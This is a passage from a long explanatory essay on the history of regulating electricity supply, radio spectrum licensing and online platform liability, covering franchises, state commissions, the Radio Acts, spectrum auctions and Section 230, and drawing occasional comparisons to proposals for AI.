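Shiman found that the difference in gas prices was not the whole explanation. Only about 21 cents of it came from the higher cost of American coal and labour. Some 70 cents was extra profit, and he attributes the remaining 55 to inefficiency and bribes. American gas companies could therefore have cut their prices to drive out electric light, but for years they mostly did not. American cities bought arc lamps because they were brighter. Most paid between 5 and 40 per cent more than for gas, and New York, as it added more lamps, was paying over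 three times as much by 1885. Electricity cost less in Britain because coal and labour did, but councils would not pay more for it than for gas. The vestry of Chelsea, a London parish council, kept gas lighting after receiving a bid for electric street lighting at twice its gas bill.

Shiman mainly compares arc street lamps, which were only part of the market, and he lists the 1882 Act and hostile local authorities among the causes. Together, the three explanations suggest that the crash drove investors away, cheap gas made British councils hard to win over, and the purchase clause gave investors good reason to stay away until Parliament changed it. Kennedy and Delargy attribute the lasting damage less to the 21-year period than to the decision to put local authorities in charge of supply, since town boundaries stayed fixed while the right size for a power station kept growing.

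### City franchises in the United States

American lawmakers made no national decision of this kind. An electric company got a corporate charter, usually from the state, and then a franchise from the city to use its streets, often for a fixed number of years. Cities could experiment, and a bad choice in one did not stop the others. According to Shiman, the United States had almost 2,000 central power stations by 1891, while Britain had 25 in 1889, by one count.

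Many cities granted several franchises for the same area. *The Origins of Political Electricity* reports that some 45 firms had the legal right to supply electricity in Chicago in 1907. Robert Bradley, who ran an energy institute in Houston and wrote as an opponent of utility regulation, considers this a good period for consumers. Average prices fell from 3.36 cents per kilowatt-hour in 1902 to 2.89 cents in 1907. But they kept falling at much the same pace after most states had moved to regulated monopoly, reaching 1.97 cents in 1917. Better generators lowered costs under both systems, so the figures don't show which served customers better.

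*Capture or contract?* (Lyon and Wilson, 2012) explains a serious weakness of franchises. A company cannot move its power station and cables to another town, so once it has built them, city politicians can demand a bribe by threatening to let in a competitor. Stories of such threats were common. Many states also let cities set new prices when a contract ran out, and a city could set them too low for the company to recover what it had spent. A company that foresees this will build less, or ask for more money at the start.

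Technology also strained the system. Alternating current could travel long distances, and larger generators were cheaper to run. Lyon and Wilson calculate that by 1917 a power station had to produce at least 200,000 megawatt-hours a year to reach the lowest cost, enough for about a third of the average state. A company of that size had to deal with dozens of city governments, and any of them could hold out for better terms.

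Some companies wanted to get away from city governments for reasons other than corruption. Troesken (1994), in *The Institutional Antecedents of State Utility Regulation*, studied Chicago's gas companies, which had a similar history. In 1900 the city ordered them to cut their price from $1.00 to 75 cents per thousand cubic feet, but a federal court held that the city had no power to do so. Illinois gave the city that power in 1905, and the price fell to 85 cents the next year. In 1913 the state created its own commission, which took over regulation. Troesken finds the evidence consistent with the idea that the gas companies lobbied for the state commission because the city had been harder on them.

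### Samuel Insull and the state commissions

Samuel Insull, the head of Chicago Edison, did more than anyone else to persuade the electrical industry to accept state regulation. On 7 June 1898 he spoke in Chicago as president of the National Electric Light Association, the trade body that had called the wiring conference two years earlier. Public Utilities Fortnightly's *1898's Historic Speech* reprints the main passages. Insull argued that competition frightened investors and so made capital expensive for companies. He said customers would get the best service at the lowest price if one company had exclusive control of a territory, with public bodies protecting them by fixing its charges at "cost plus a reasonable profit". A company in a safer position would pay less interest and could therefore charge less.

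Insull stood to gain from the plan because he was buying up competitors in Chicago, and new ones could appear as long as the city could issue new franchises. But his reasoning about interest rates also applied to Britain. Under the 1882 Act, a company had a short and uncertain future but no limit on its profits in the meantime. Insull was willing to accept a limit on profits in return for a secure future.

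Most of his colleagues opposed him at first because they feared a regulator as much as a competitor. The prospect that cities would take over their companies changed their minds. In 1907 a committee of the association led by Insull warned that this would happen if competition continued, and called for exclusive franchises with prices based on cost. That year the National Civic Federation, which included business, labour and academic members, published a three-volume report that also favoured regulated monopoly. One of its contributors, the economist John Commons, drafted Wisconsin's law of 1907, which other states copied.

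Sources differ on which state regulated electricity first, mostly because they define regulation differently. Massachusetts set up a gas commission in 1885 and added electricity in 1887, but Troesken describes its powers as limited. New York created a gas and electricity commission in 1905 and reorganised it as a full public service commission in 1907, when Wisconsin and Georgia also acted. Bradley counts 33 commissions with power over electricity by 1915, including one for the District of Columbia, and 40 by 1934.

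The Wisconsin law made existing franchises open-ended, so companies no longer had to worry about their contracts running out. A new company needed a certificate of "convenience and necessity", meaning the commission had to agree that the public needed the company. The commission also controlled prices, service and the issue of shares and bonds. Protected territory in exchange for price control became the standard arrangement for American electricity, and some writers now propose it for AI.

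### How cost-of-service regulation sets a price

Insull's "cost plus a reasonable profit" grew into cost-of-service regulation, in which a utility recovers its approved costs plus an allowed return on the capital it has invested. The commission works out how much income the company needs in a year:

Required income = operating costs + depreciation + taxes + (allowed rate of return × rate base)

The rate base is the value of the plant a company uses to serve its customers, minus the depreciation those customers have already paid for.

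Suppose a company has spent $1,000,000 on its plant and has recovered $200,000 of that through depreciation. Its rate base is $800,000, and a return of 7 per cent comes to $56,000. With operating costs of $90,000, depreciation of $40,000 and taxes of $14,000, the company needs $200,000 a year. If it sells 8 million kilowatt-hours, the price is 2.5 cents each, close to the American average in 1912.

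Insull argued that a protected territory lowers the interest a company must pay. If investors in this example accept 5 per cent instead of 7, the return they require falls to $40,000 and the price could fall to 2.3 cents. Customers gain only if the commission lowers the allowed return to match, which it can do only if it knows what return investors would accept.

The formula also gives the company some less helpful incentives. If the company cuts its operating costs by $10,000, it keeps the saving only until the commission next reviews the price, and then customers get it. The company therefore has less reason to economise than a firm in a competitive market. Profit comes only from the rate base, so the company has a reason to build more plant than it needs whenever the allowed return is higher than the cost of its capital. It also gains from any increase in the official value of the plant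 it already has. If its accountants persuaded the commission in the example to value the plant at its original $1,000,000, the return would rise to $70,000 and the price to almost 2.7 cents.

### Who gained from the commissions

In 1962 George Stigler and Claire Friedland tested what economists had generally assumed for half a century, that commissions kept prices down. They used data from the early 1920s, when about a third of states still had no commission. After allowing for fuel costs, hydroelectric power, incomes and the share of people living in cities, they found that prices in regulated and unregulated states differed by less than 5 per cent, and the difference was statistically weak. Many economists took this to mean that regulation achieved very little.

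The calculation contained two mistakes, which the economist Sam Peltzman described in the Chicago Booth Review (1993). A statistical model usually marks a regulated state with a 1 and an unregulated one with a 0. This data set marked regulated states with a 10, which made the estimate ten times too small. The model also used base-10 logarithms instead of natural logarithms, which shrank the estimate by a further factor of about 2.3. With both mistakes corrected, the data imply that regulation lowered prices by about a quarter and raised output by more than half. But the result was still statistically weak and could easily be due to chance.

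Even a firm result of this kind would have been hard to interpret. Gregg Jarrell argued in 1978 that states without commissions were still regulated through their cities' franchise contracts. He also found that the states that adopted commissions early had lower prices before they did so, which means a comparison made in the 1920s could credit commissions with low prices that predated them. Over time, prices fell more slowly in the early-adopting states than elsewhere. Jarrell concluded that this was regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees instead of the public.

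Jarrell's finding has another possible explanation. If franchises had left companies too nervous to build, somewhat higher prices might have been needed to get enough power stations built. Later studies of which states acted first fit this view. In 2006 Christopher Knittel found that states that created commissions early tended to have shortages of generating capacity, few homes with electricity, and low prices. In 2008 John Neufeld found that states with more capacity per person created them earlier, which suggests that companies and investors wanted to protect what they had already built. Both studies are about why states created commissions and do not measure whether companies then built more.

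Lyon and Wilson measured investment in generating capacity because the two theories predict different effects on it. If commissions gave investors security, companies should have built more power stations. If companies had captured their commissions, they could raise prices, and would then sell less electricity and need less plant. Lyon and Wilson used the federal census of power companies, taken every five years from 1902 to 1937, to compare the growth of private generating capacity in each state before and after a commission took effect. They allowed for the growth of cities and manufacturing, how heavily companies used their existing plant, and how much capacity the state already had.

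They found less investment under state regulation. In an average five-year period, private capacity grew by about 120 per cent in states without a commission. In the estimate they use for longer-run projections, growth was about 50 percentage points lower in states with a commission. The gap was widest in states with fast-growing cities. They estimate that without state regulation, California would have had almost three times as much capacity in 1937, while New Hampshire would have had only 2 per cent more.

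Those projections compound an uncertain estimate over many years, and the size of the effect depends on how the model treats differences between states. In the simplest version, the effect is small and statistically insignificant. Its direction is more reliable, since investment is lower under commissions in every version for a state with average urban growth. The slow fall in prices that Jarrell found might partly reflect that states with high prices had further to fall, but this would not explain why companies also built less.

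Lower investment does not prove capture. Where a city had let in several companies, some of their power stations duplicated one another, and a commission that ended the duplication would reduce investment without harming customers. Output should not have suffered in that case, but Lyon and Wilson found that it also grew more slowly after states adopted regulation, although they acknowledge that William Hausman and Neufeld had reached a somewhat different result in 2002. On balance the evidence favours Jarrell over the view that commissions brought more investment, but it comes from a few dozen states that chose when to regulate.

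Investors may have backed the commissions expecting protection, and then found an easier way to profit from them. In a 1979 study, Jarrell found that the official value of utilities' plant was unusually high in states with commissions, and argued that companies had used their influence to have it raised. In the worked example, raising that value brings in an extra $14,000 a year with no new generators.

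## Radio licences from 1912 to the first auctions

Electricity companies needed permission to trade because their cables ran along public streets. Radio stations didn't use the streets, but they could drown each other out if they sent on the same wavelength. The US Congress treated radio first as safety equipment for ships, then as a kind of telegraph, and only in 1927 as broadcasting. By then a licensing law meant for telegraph stations had collapsed, and some broadcasters were claiming rights to their wavelengths.

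### Ship radio and the Act of 1912

The first federal radio law, reprinted in Lewis's *Radio Laws of the United States* (1931), regulated one use of radio, on ships. From July 1911, an ocean-going passenger steamer with fifty or more people on board could not leave an American port without a skilled operator and a working radio that could reach at least 100 miles by day or night. Steamers that sailed only between ports less than 200 miles apart were exempt. The company that installed the radio had to agree in writing to exchange messages with stations using rival systems, since a ship in trouble needs an answer from whoever is nearest.

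In July 1912, three months after the *Titanic* sank, Congress tightened these rules. A ship now needed a backup power supply that could run the transmitter for four hours, and two operators so that one was always on duty. The only operator on the *Californian*, which was near the *Titanic*, had gone to bed before the distress calls began. As with the wiring rules, an inspector could check all this before anything went wrong.

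The Radio Act of 13 August 1912 went much further, requiring a licence from the Secretary of Commerce and Labor for anyone whose signals crossed a state border or interfered with signals from outside the state. Anyone who transmitted without one risked a fine of up to $500 and the loss of the equipment. Congress put the technical rules in the Act itself, so the Secretary had little say over them.

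Most of the rules divided up wavelengths. Radio waves travel about 300,000 kilometres a second, so anyone who knows a station's wavelength can work out its frequency:

frequency in kilohertz = 300,000 ÷ wavelength in metres

Congress kept wavelengths between 600 and 1,600 metres (500 to about 188 kHz) for the government, and private stations could not normally use them. Ships and public coast stations had to be able to send on 300 and 600 metres. Private stations that did no commercial or experimental work, most of them amateurs, were limited to one kilowatt and to wavelengths of 200 metres or less. Engineers thought such short waves were of little use over long distances, but in the 1920s amateurs used them to reach Europe.

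Other rules made stations share the airwaves. Every station had to stop sending when it heard a distress call. Near a naval station, a private station that caused interference had to stay silent for the first fifteen minutes of each hour, and the naval station could transmit only then. Congress also set a numerical limit on how quickly each burst of waves could die away, because a burst that fades fast spreads over many frequencies.

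The licence resembled an entry in a register. The House committee compared licensing to the documentation of the country's 25,000 merchant ships, and the chairman of the Senate committee told his colleagues that the Secretary would have to issue a licence to anyone who applied. In October 1912 the Attorney General confirmed that the Secretary had no general power to regulate radio.

Congress anticipated voice radio. The Senate committee's report, which judges later quoted in *General Electric Co. v. Federal Radio Commission* (1929), explained that the bill used the term "radio communication" to cover the human voice as well as telegraphy. Experiments with voice had so far had only occasional success. The committee expected that Congress could adjust the law once they succeeded, but for now "it deals with the art as it exists to-day". However, the Act was about messages from one point to another,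 and it gave nobody the power to choose between stations that all wanted to reach the same public.

### The Secretary loses his powers

On 2 November 1920 the Pittsburgh station KDKA broadcast the results of the presidential election. According to the Federal Judicial Center's *Early Radio in the Federal Courts*, most people count this as the first commercial broadcast, although some radio historians dispute it. Other stations soon followed, and Herbert Hoover, who became Secretary of Commerce in 1921, used the 1912 Act to assign them wavelengths, hours and power. General Electric's station WGY in Schenectady, New York, received its first licence in February 1922. It lasted three months and allowed 1,500 watts at 360 metres. Hoover's department kept renewing it for three months at a time, and the station's power eventually rose to 50,000 watts.

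The first challenge came from Intercity Radio, a telegraph company that had sent messages between New York and other cities since January 1920. When its licence ran out in November 1921, Hoover refused a new one because he could find no wavelength that would not interfere with other stations. Intercity sued, and in *Hoover v. Intercity Radio Co. Inc* (1923) the federal appeals court in Washington ordered him to issue the licence. The judges reasoned that Congress had tried to reduce interference but had not expected to prevent it. Hoover could pick the wavelength he thought would cause the least interference, but he could not turn away a qualified applicant.

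In 1926 Herbert Hoover, the Secretary of Commerce, lost most of his remaining power to regulate radio. The Zenith Radio Corporation's licence for a station near Chicago allowed it to broadcast only on Thursdays from 10 pm to midnight, and only if General Electric did not want the time for its Denver station. In December 1925 Zenith broadcast at other times and on a different wavelength, 329.5 metres instead of 332.4. The government prosecuted and lost.

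In *United States v. Zenith Radio Corporation* (1926), Judge Wilkerson of the federal court in Chicago ruled for Zenith. He held that Congress had put its own regulations in the Act and had given the Secretary no power to add more. He also found that Congress had set no rule for dividing hours between Zenith and General Electric, and warned that if the Act did let the Secretary divide them, such an unguided power might be unconstitutional. The ruling was fairly narrow, since it decided only that Zenith had not committed the crime it was charged with.

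Hoover did not appeal. Instead, he asked the Attorney General what powers he still had, according to the Chicago Tribune's (1928) book about its own radio station. Summarising the Attorney General's opinion in a later case, *United States v. American Bond & Mortgage Co* (1929), Wilkerson wrote that the Secretary had to license everyone who qualified but could not assign channels, fix hours, limit power or set an end date for a licence. In July 1926 Hoover announced that he would stop enforcing the assignments.

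### The scramble for channels and the Oak Leaves ruling

Stations moved to better wavelengths, raised their power and broadcast when they liked, and many new stations opened. Lawyers called the next seven months the "breakdown of the law". Two stations on neighbouring frequencies could produce a steady whistle in the receiver, and two on the same frequency could come through together or drown each other out. A signal too weak to follow can still spoil a stronger one, so interference reached a long way. Engineers in the American Bond & Mortgage case testified that a 5,000-watt station could at times ruin its channel for every other station in the country.

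Economists disagree about whether broadcasting would have fallen into this state without the legal rulings. Hazlett (1998), in *Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum Users*, argues that it would not. For six years Hoover's department had in effect protected whoever used a wavelength first and had let owners sell their stations with the licence attached. The Chicago Tribune, which had its own station to protect, called this "rather makeshift" but agreed that it had worked. But Zenith was allowed only two hours a week, subject to the wishes of a station in Denver, which suggests that the system was already badly short of wavelengths before anyone broke the rules.

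The Tribune soon asked a court to protect its frequency. Its station, WGN, had used 302.8 metres since December 1925 and had an audience of more than 500,000, according to Moultry's summary of the case for law students, *Tribune Co. v. Oak Leaves Broadcasting Station, Inc*. In autumn 1926 the Oak Leaves station moved to a nearby frequency and interfered with WGN. The Tribune argued that it had used its frequency first, had spent money on the station, and had listeners who knew where to find it. In November an Illinois state court agreed and ordered Oak Leaves to stay at least 50 kHz away.

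Under an old idea in property law, a person who takes up an unowned resource and uses it can stop others from spoiling it. The magazine Radio Broadcast reported in *The Courts Aid in the Radio Tangle* (1927) that several courts had recently upheld such rights, or were about to. Judges might therefore have built a system of private rights in wavelengths case by case.

It would have left many stations without a place. The broadcasting band ran from 550 to 1,500 kHz, which left room for only 20 stations at a time if they were 50 kHz apart, and the Chicago area had more than forty. Some could have shared hours, and better receivers would later make closer spacing possible, but in the short run the latecomers would have had to buy a place or close.

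Congress moved quickly to stop these claims. On 8 December 1926, while the two houses were still arguing over a full bill, it passed a resolution that limited broadcasting licences to ninety days. To get or renew a licence, a station had to sign away any claim to a wavelength based on having used it before.

### The Radio Act of 1927

The full Act followed on 23 February 1927. It provided for the use of channels, "but not the ownership thereof", and required every licence to state that it gave no rights beyond its term. Broadcasting licences could last at most three years. Holders of licences under the 1912 Act had sixty days before they faced penalties for operating without a new one.

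Congress gave a new Federal Radio Commission the power to choose between applicants, although it originally expected the Secretary of Commerce to take back most of the work after a year. The commission had five members, each from a different region. No more than three could belong to one party, and none could have a financial interest in radio. The commission could assign frequencies, power and hours, and it had to grant a licence if doing so would serve the "public interest, convenience, or necessity". An applicant it meant to refuse could demand a hearing and then go to the appeals court in Washington.

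The wording resembled the "convenience and necessity" test in Wisconsin's electricity law. But radio stations charged their listeners nothing, so the commission had to judge them without a price or an agreed measure of quality, and Congress did not define the public interest for it. The Act did set some specific rules. A station that let one election candidate speak had to offer the others the same opportunity, and it had to announce who had paid for a programme. Foreigners could not hold a licence, and neither could companies that courts had found guilty of monopolising radio.

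The commission then had to fit the existing stations into the band. Engineers at the time thought stations needed to be 10 kHz apart, which left room for 96 channels. Canada had exclusive use of six, which left 90. In 1928 Congress required the commission to divide these equally among five regions. The commission set aside 40 channels, eight per region, for powerful stations that had the frequency to themselves at night, and put smaller stations on the other 50.

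Some stations lost their licences as a result. In May 1928 the owners of a 5,000-watt station outside Chicago learned that the commission was not satisfied that renewing their licence would serve the public. They presented letters from listeners praising the programmes and clear reception. At the end of August the commission gave their frequency to two stations in Texas and refused the renewal. It had 196 applications from the same region, and its engineers calculated that another station on the frequency would cut the Texas stations' coverage from about 500,000 square miles to 18,000. The owners threatened to go on broadcasting without a licence, and the government went to court to stop them.

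### Why Congress chose discretionary licences

The economist Ronald Coase started the modern argument in 1959 with an article on the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which had replaced the radio commission in 1934. The Supreme Court had adopted the usual defence of licensing in 1943, reasoning that there were too few frequencies for everyone who wanted one, so radio needed the government as much as cars needed traffic control. Coase replied that land, labour and capital are scarce too, and the United States normally allocates those by price. He also rejected the aim of keeping interference to a minimum, because the programmes lost by preventing interference can be worth more than the harm it would do.

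Suppose station A could earn $50,000 a year on a clear channel and station B could earn $30,000, but if both transmit they spoil each other's signal and earn $15,000 each. If A owns the channel, it will keep it, because B would offer at most $30,000 a year. If B owns it, A can pay B $40,000 a year for it, and both are better off. As long as bargaining costs little, A ends up on the air without an official having to work out which station is worth more, and the choice of first owner affects only who gets the money.

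General Electric's station WGY was a real case of this kind. In 1928 the radio commission ordered it to stop broadcasting each evening at sunset in California, to protect an Oakland station on the same frequency. In December that meant going off the air at about eight o'clock, WGY's local time. General Electric also owned the Oakland station, so the interference would affect its own broadcasts, yet it still wanted WGY on the air all evening. The appeals court overruled the commission in 1929, noting that more than two million people lived within 100 miles of WGY.

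Congress knew that wavelengths could become private property and wanted to prevent it. In January 1926 Senator Robert Howell of Nebraska told a committee that he wanted stations to give up any claim to the airwaves because he hoped to force such claims "to the surface now, and not 25 years from now". The resolution of December 1926 required every applicant to give up any such claim. Coase thought Congress had made a mistake, and Hazlett quotes his conclusion that the possibility of using prices "has never been seriously faced". The record does not support that conclusion as a claim about private ownership.

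Coase was closer to the truth about selling licences, since nothing suggests that Congress considered auctions in 1927 and turned them down. The early attempts to charge for the airwaves that Hazlett lists, from 1927 to 1932, were all for annual fees. He credits the first published proposal for an auction to a law student, Leo Herzel, in 1951. A chief economist of the FCC replied that such ideas belonged to a realm where economists "amuse themselves".

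Hazlett thinks the arrangement came about because broadcasters and politicians both gained from it. Under the rule in Oak Leaves, anyone could have started a station on an empty frequency and then defended it. Established broadcasters preferred a commission that would keep newcomers out, and politicians wanted influence over a medium that could make or ruin their careers. In return for protection, broadcasters accepted vague duties to the public. He points out that Senator Clarence Dill, who wrote the 1927 Act, recalled that the industry had been the first to suggest the "public interest" test. Hazlett also believes that Hoover deliberately let the airwaves become chaotic to make Congress act.

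Hoover had wanted a stronger law for years, but his behaviour in July 1926 is weak evidence of a plan, because the Attorney General had just told him that he had no power to do what he had been doing. The Oak Leaves ruling is also a doubtful cause of the 1927 Radio Act. The economist Charlotte Twight has objected that Congress was moving towards legislation months before the ruling. In *Oak Leaves and the Origins of the 1927 Radio Act* (1998), Hazlett replied that her evidence supported his account and that the ruling had "helped motivate" Congress, which is a more modest claim than calling it the turning point.

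Moss and Fein (2003), in *Radio Regulation Revisited*, reviewed the hearings and debates and found that lawmakers talked a great deal about political power. In 1924 Hoover told a committee that no single group should ever decide what Americans could hear. In 1926 Representative Luther Johnson of Texas argued that if a trust bought every newspaper in the country, somebody could start another, but if it bought the main radio stations, no frequencies would be left for a rival. American politics would then be "largely at the mercy" of the owners, he said.

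The sale of stations worried these lawmakers most. Senator James Couzens of Michigan asked what would stop one company from buying every station in Chicago, since the Commerce Department routinely transferred the licence to the buyer. An official replied that without transfers a station would be worth only its scrap value if the owner died or gave up. Couzens accepted that owners could sell their equipment, but he objected to "creating a franchise value for the privilege to broadcast". Coase's system gives each channel to whoever will pay most for it, and Couzens feared that one buyer might pay most for all of them.

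Moss and Fein also cite the text of the Act. It banned foreigners from buying stations, which is odd if Congress was serving established broadcasters, since fewer buyers means lower prices. Its rules against monopoly are also hard to explain that way. Johnson opposed the House bill because he thought it too weak on monopoly, which would be strange if his speeches were a cover for a deal with the industry. Still, most of this evidence is what politicians chose to say in public, and Moss and Fein accept that broadcasters benefited and that self-interest may have played a part.

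By the end of 1938, according to the Federal Judicial Center, 341 of the country's 660 commercial stations belonged to one of three national networks, and network stations used 97 per cent of the night-time broadcasting power. In 1941 the FCC responded with rules against restrictive network contracts, including a type that had stopped stations from carrying the 1939 World Series because another network had the rights. The Supreme Court upheld the rules in 1943, so the FCC did eventually use its licensing power against concentration, but only after the networks had grown very large.

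Congress also had a chance to change course in 1934, after seven years of watching how the 1927 Act worked, but it re-enacted the Act in whole. Hazlett (2014), in *The Rationality of U.S. Regulation of the Broadcast Spectrum*, takes this as proof that lawmakers had got what they wanted, which would count against both rival theories. The re-enactment is strong evidence against the idea of a simple mistake, but weaker evidence against Moss and Fein, who suggest that regulators saw bland commercial networks as less dangerous than stations run by a political or religious cause.

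Congress probably refused to let anyone own a wavelength because it feared private control. Lawmakers expressed that fear before Oak Leaves and wrote it into the Act. Hazlett's account better explains why the system then lasted so long, since by then both the established stations and the politicians stood to lose if it changed.

Other governments also treated radio as a special case, and Moss and Fein note that none left it to the market. In Britain the Post Office controlled radio licences and did not want to choose between rival firms, so in 1922 it had the manufacturers form a single British Broadcasting Company, which listeners paid for through a licence fee. The company became a public corporation, the BBC, in 1927, and kept its monopoly of television until 1955 and of radio until 1973. Britain avoided a scramble for channels by having only one broadcaster, the outcome Johnson feared,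 but under public instead of private ownership.

### Comparative hearings

When several applicants wanted the same licence, the American commission held a comparative hearing. Each argued that it would serve the public best, and the commission ranked them. The winner paid nothing for the licence.

For a while it was hard to find out what the ranking was based on. In 1930 Congress limited the appeals court to questions of law, and the judges became very reluctant to interfere. By 1938 they had set aside the regulators' findings only once in seven years. But they had begun to ask for reasons. In 1937 they overturned a refusal because the FCC had called an applicant too poor without stating how much money a station needed. A year later they told the FCC that it could not declare a new station against the public interest without giving the underlying facts, such as how much interference the station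 would cause.

The hearings did little to improve programmes. The economist Harvey Levin found that television licensing mostly raised broadcasters' profits and did little for variety or quality. He estimated that about 80 per cent of the profits of the main group of television stations came from the value of the free licence. Owners could sell their stations, licence included, so a buyer often paid the market price to the winner of a hearing instead of to the government. Henry Geller, once the FCC's chief lawyer and a firm supporter of the system, eventually called it a failure. Every three years thousands of radio stations sent pounds of paper to Washington to renew their licences, which one commissioner, James Quello, described as an expensive ritual for finding the few that had performed badly.

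### Pressure on programmes

The 1927 Act forbade the commission to censor programmes, and the First Amendment to the US Constitution also protects free speech. Officials could still influence what stations broadcast, because they decided whether a station kept its licence. Hazlett compares this influence to the way the brewer Coors controlled its wholesalers. Coors beer spoiled if wholesalers handled it badly, and the company could not watch them all. So it gave them very profitable territories and kept the right to cancel their contracts. A wholesaler with that much to lose would be careful without supervision.

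Because broadcasting licences were free and temporary, regulators hardly ever needed to issue an order. A speech hinting at displeasure was enough to make stations cautious, which critics called "regulation by the raised eyebrow". In 1987, Congress was considering the Fairness Doctrine, a rule that stations had to cover controversial subjects and give opposing views. Representative John Dingell, who chaired the committee responsible for broadcasting, openly warned broadcasters that if they got rid of the doctrine, he might propose that they pay for their frequencies or lose their protection from competition. The FCC abolished the doctrine that August.

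Courts accepted more control over radio than over newspapers, partly because the licences were free. In 1969 the Supreme Court argued that if a hundred people want licences for ten frequencies, none of them can have an absolute right to broadcast. A federal appeals court went further in 1974, when the buyer of a classical music station planned to switch to contemporary music. The judges held that keeping a viable format that many listeners preferred was generally in the public interest. They added that Congress had chosen to give the channels away instead of auctioning them, so it must have meant to regulate more than a market would.

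Hazlett concludes that an auction would have removed the legal basis for this control. If applicants had to bid, the number willing to pay the going price would match the number of licences available. Moss and Fein reply that this solves only the economic shortage. A market in votes would also balance supply and demand, but it would leave political power with the people who could afford it.

Nobody can measure how much the pressure changed what stations broadcast. The FCC renewed nearly all licences, so it rarely carried out the threat, and a station that drops a story out of caution leaves no record of it. Hazlett cites several books documenting partisan censorship by governments of the day. They show that politicians sometimes used the power, but not how often stations censored themselves.

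### Delays for newcomers

Anyone with a new kind of radio service needed the FCC to set aside frequencies for it and then choose who could use them. Established stations could oppose the newcomer at both stages, and they lost nothing if the decisions were delayed.

FM radio, which sounds clearer than the older AM, is the usual example. It was on the air before the Second World War. In 1945 the FCC moved it to different frequencies, which made existing receivers useless and left FM to start again with no audience. The FCC said the move was meant to avoid interference from distant signals, so it was not necessarily a favour to AM stations. A Hoover Institution review of Hazlett's later book, *The Political Spectrum*, reports that he blames regulation for slowing both FM and cable television.

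The FCC also controlled interference by leaving channels empty. Hazlett, Porter and Smith (2011), in *Radio Spectrum and the Disruptive Clarity of Ronald Coase*, calculate that about 83 per cent of local television channels were still empty after the United States switched off analogue television. They estimate that opening the band to other services could be worth more than $1 trillion to consumers. That figure assumes the remaining stations would move to cable or satellite, and it relies on guesses about future demand. But it illustrates a loss that the hearings could not reveal, because a company whose service did not yet exist was rarely there to argue for it.

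### Lotteries and auctions

Mobile telephones finally made the hearings unworkable. The FCC planned two licences in each of 734 local markets. It used hearings for the first thirty markets, between 1982 and 1984, and still had 1,408 licences to award. In 1981 Congress had refused to let the FCC auction licences but had allowed it to hold lotteries for services other than broadcasting.

The lotteries ended arguments over merit, but because winners could sell their licences, they also attracted people who had no intention of running a telephone company. Applicants had to show that they could build and run a network, so specialist firms began producing the engineering plans and financial papers in bulk. The FCC received nearly 400,000 applications, or more than 280 for each licence. Hazlett estimates that the applications cost between $500 million and $1 billion in total, or roughly $1,250 to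 $2,500 each, and almost all of that money was spent on unsuccessful ones. He estimates that the Treasury lost several times as much by not selling the licences.

Congress authorised auctions in 1993, largely because the government wanted the money. The first began on 25 July 1994, 67 years after the Radio Act. It raised $617 million from ten national licences for paging services, after 47 rounds of bidding over five days. Early the next year, 99 licences for mobile phone services raised $7 billion. By the end of 2008 the FCC had held 73 auctions and sold 27,484 licences for $52.6 billion.

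Hazlett and colleagues, who admire Coase, call the auctions a textbook success and credit them with saving the country about $17 billion in economic losses. They describe that figure, about a third of the receipts, as a rule of thumb. The auctions also had problems. In one sale the FCC offered small businesses easy credit, and some of the winners declared bankruptcy instead of paying. The paging services from the first auction never made a profit, but the loss fell on the bidders who had misjudged the market.

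An auction also changes less than Coase wanted. He proposed that owners decide how to use their frequencies and trade them freely. The FCC gave mobile phone companies much of that freedom, but still decided which parts of the spectrum they could have.

Congress left free-to-air radio and television out of the 1993 law, so they stayed under the old rules for several more years. It also exempted all licence renewals from auction. Hazlett sees the broadcasting exception as support for his theory, since politicians gave up the power to choose licence holders only where there were no programmes to influence. Moss and Fein's account predicts the same exception, because paging companies, unlike broadcasters, have no say in what voters hear.

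## Liability protection for internet companies

American radio stations needed a licence, which gave officials a way to influence what they broadcast, but online services did not need one. If a message on an online service damaged someone's reputation, the usual remedy was a lawsuit, and in the early 1990s courts had to decide whether the injured person could sue the company as well as the author.

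### The Cubby and Stratton Oakmont rulings

Defamation law already covered print. A newspaper chooses and edits what it prints, so it is as responsible as the author for a false statement that damages someone. A bookshop or newsstand, as a distributor, is liable only if it knew about the statement or had reason to know.

In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a federal court in New York treated an online service like a bookshop. CompuServe sold access to news and discussion forums, and it carried a newsletter called Rumorville that another company wrote and uploaded. The owners of a competing newsletter sued over several statements in Rumorville, one of which called their business a "start-up scam". The court ruled for CompuServe because it had no chance to read Rumorville before subscribers did, and the owners had no evidence that it knew about the statements.

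Prodigy, a competitor that marketed itself as a family service, did more to control its message boards. It had content guidelines, software that screened for offensive words, and board leaders who could delete messages. In October 1994 an anonymous user wrote on one of the boards that the brokerage firm Stratton Oakmont had committed fraud in a share offering. The firm sued for $200 million. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995) a New York state judge held that Prodigy's control over its boards made it a publisher, responsible for what its users wrote.

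Together, the rulings penalised moderation. A service that never looked at its boards was safe until somebody complained, while one that deleted swearing risked liability for everything it left up. The cheapest way to avoid that risk was to stop moderating. Prodigy received about 60,000 messages a day, so reading them for thirty seconds each would have taken 500 hours of work a day, and thirty seconds is not enough to find out whether a share offering was honest.

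The Stratton Oakmont ruling came from a trial judge, so other courts did not have to follow it. The two sides later settled. The anonymous post may well have been true. Regulators expelled Stratton Oakmont from the brokerage business in 1996, and its president later pleaded guilty to securities fraud.

### Section 230

Representatives Christopher Cox, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, proposed an answer within months. The House adopted their amendment 420 to 4 in August 1995, and it became Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act in February 1996. The Supreme Court struck down the Act's main restrictions on indecent material in 1997, but Section 230 survived.

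Under its central sentence, subsection (c)(1), no provider or user of an "interactive computer service" may be "treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that comes from "another information content provider". Another clause protects a service that removes, in good faith, material it considers objectionable. A service could now delete some posts without becoming responsible for the rest. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, described the law's purpose in *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), writing that Congress was worried about rulings that gave services "a perverse incentive not to moderate any offensive content".

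Courts normally decide whether Section 230 applies by asking whether the defendant runs an online service, whether the claim treats it as a publisher or speaker, and whether the material came from somebody else. The law doesn't protect whoever wrote the material, including the company itself. In 2008 the full Ninth Circuit held that the flat-sharing site Roommates.com could not use Section 230 to defend questions it made users answer about their sex and sexual orientation, because it had written the questions. Whether an AI system's output counts as the company's own material is still in dispute.

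Section 230 has never covered federal criminal law, intellectual property or communications privacy. Copyright therefore needed a law of its own.

### Zeran and the effect of a complaint

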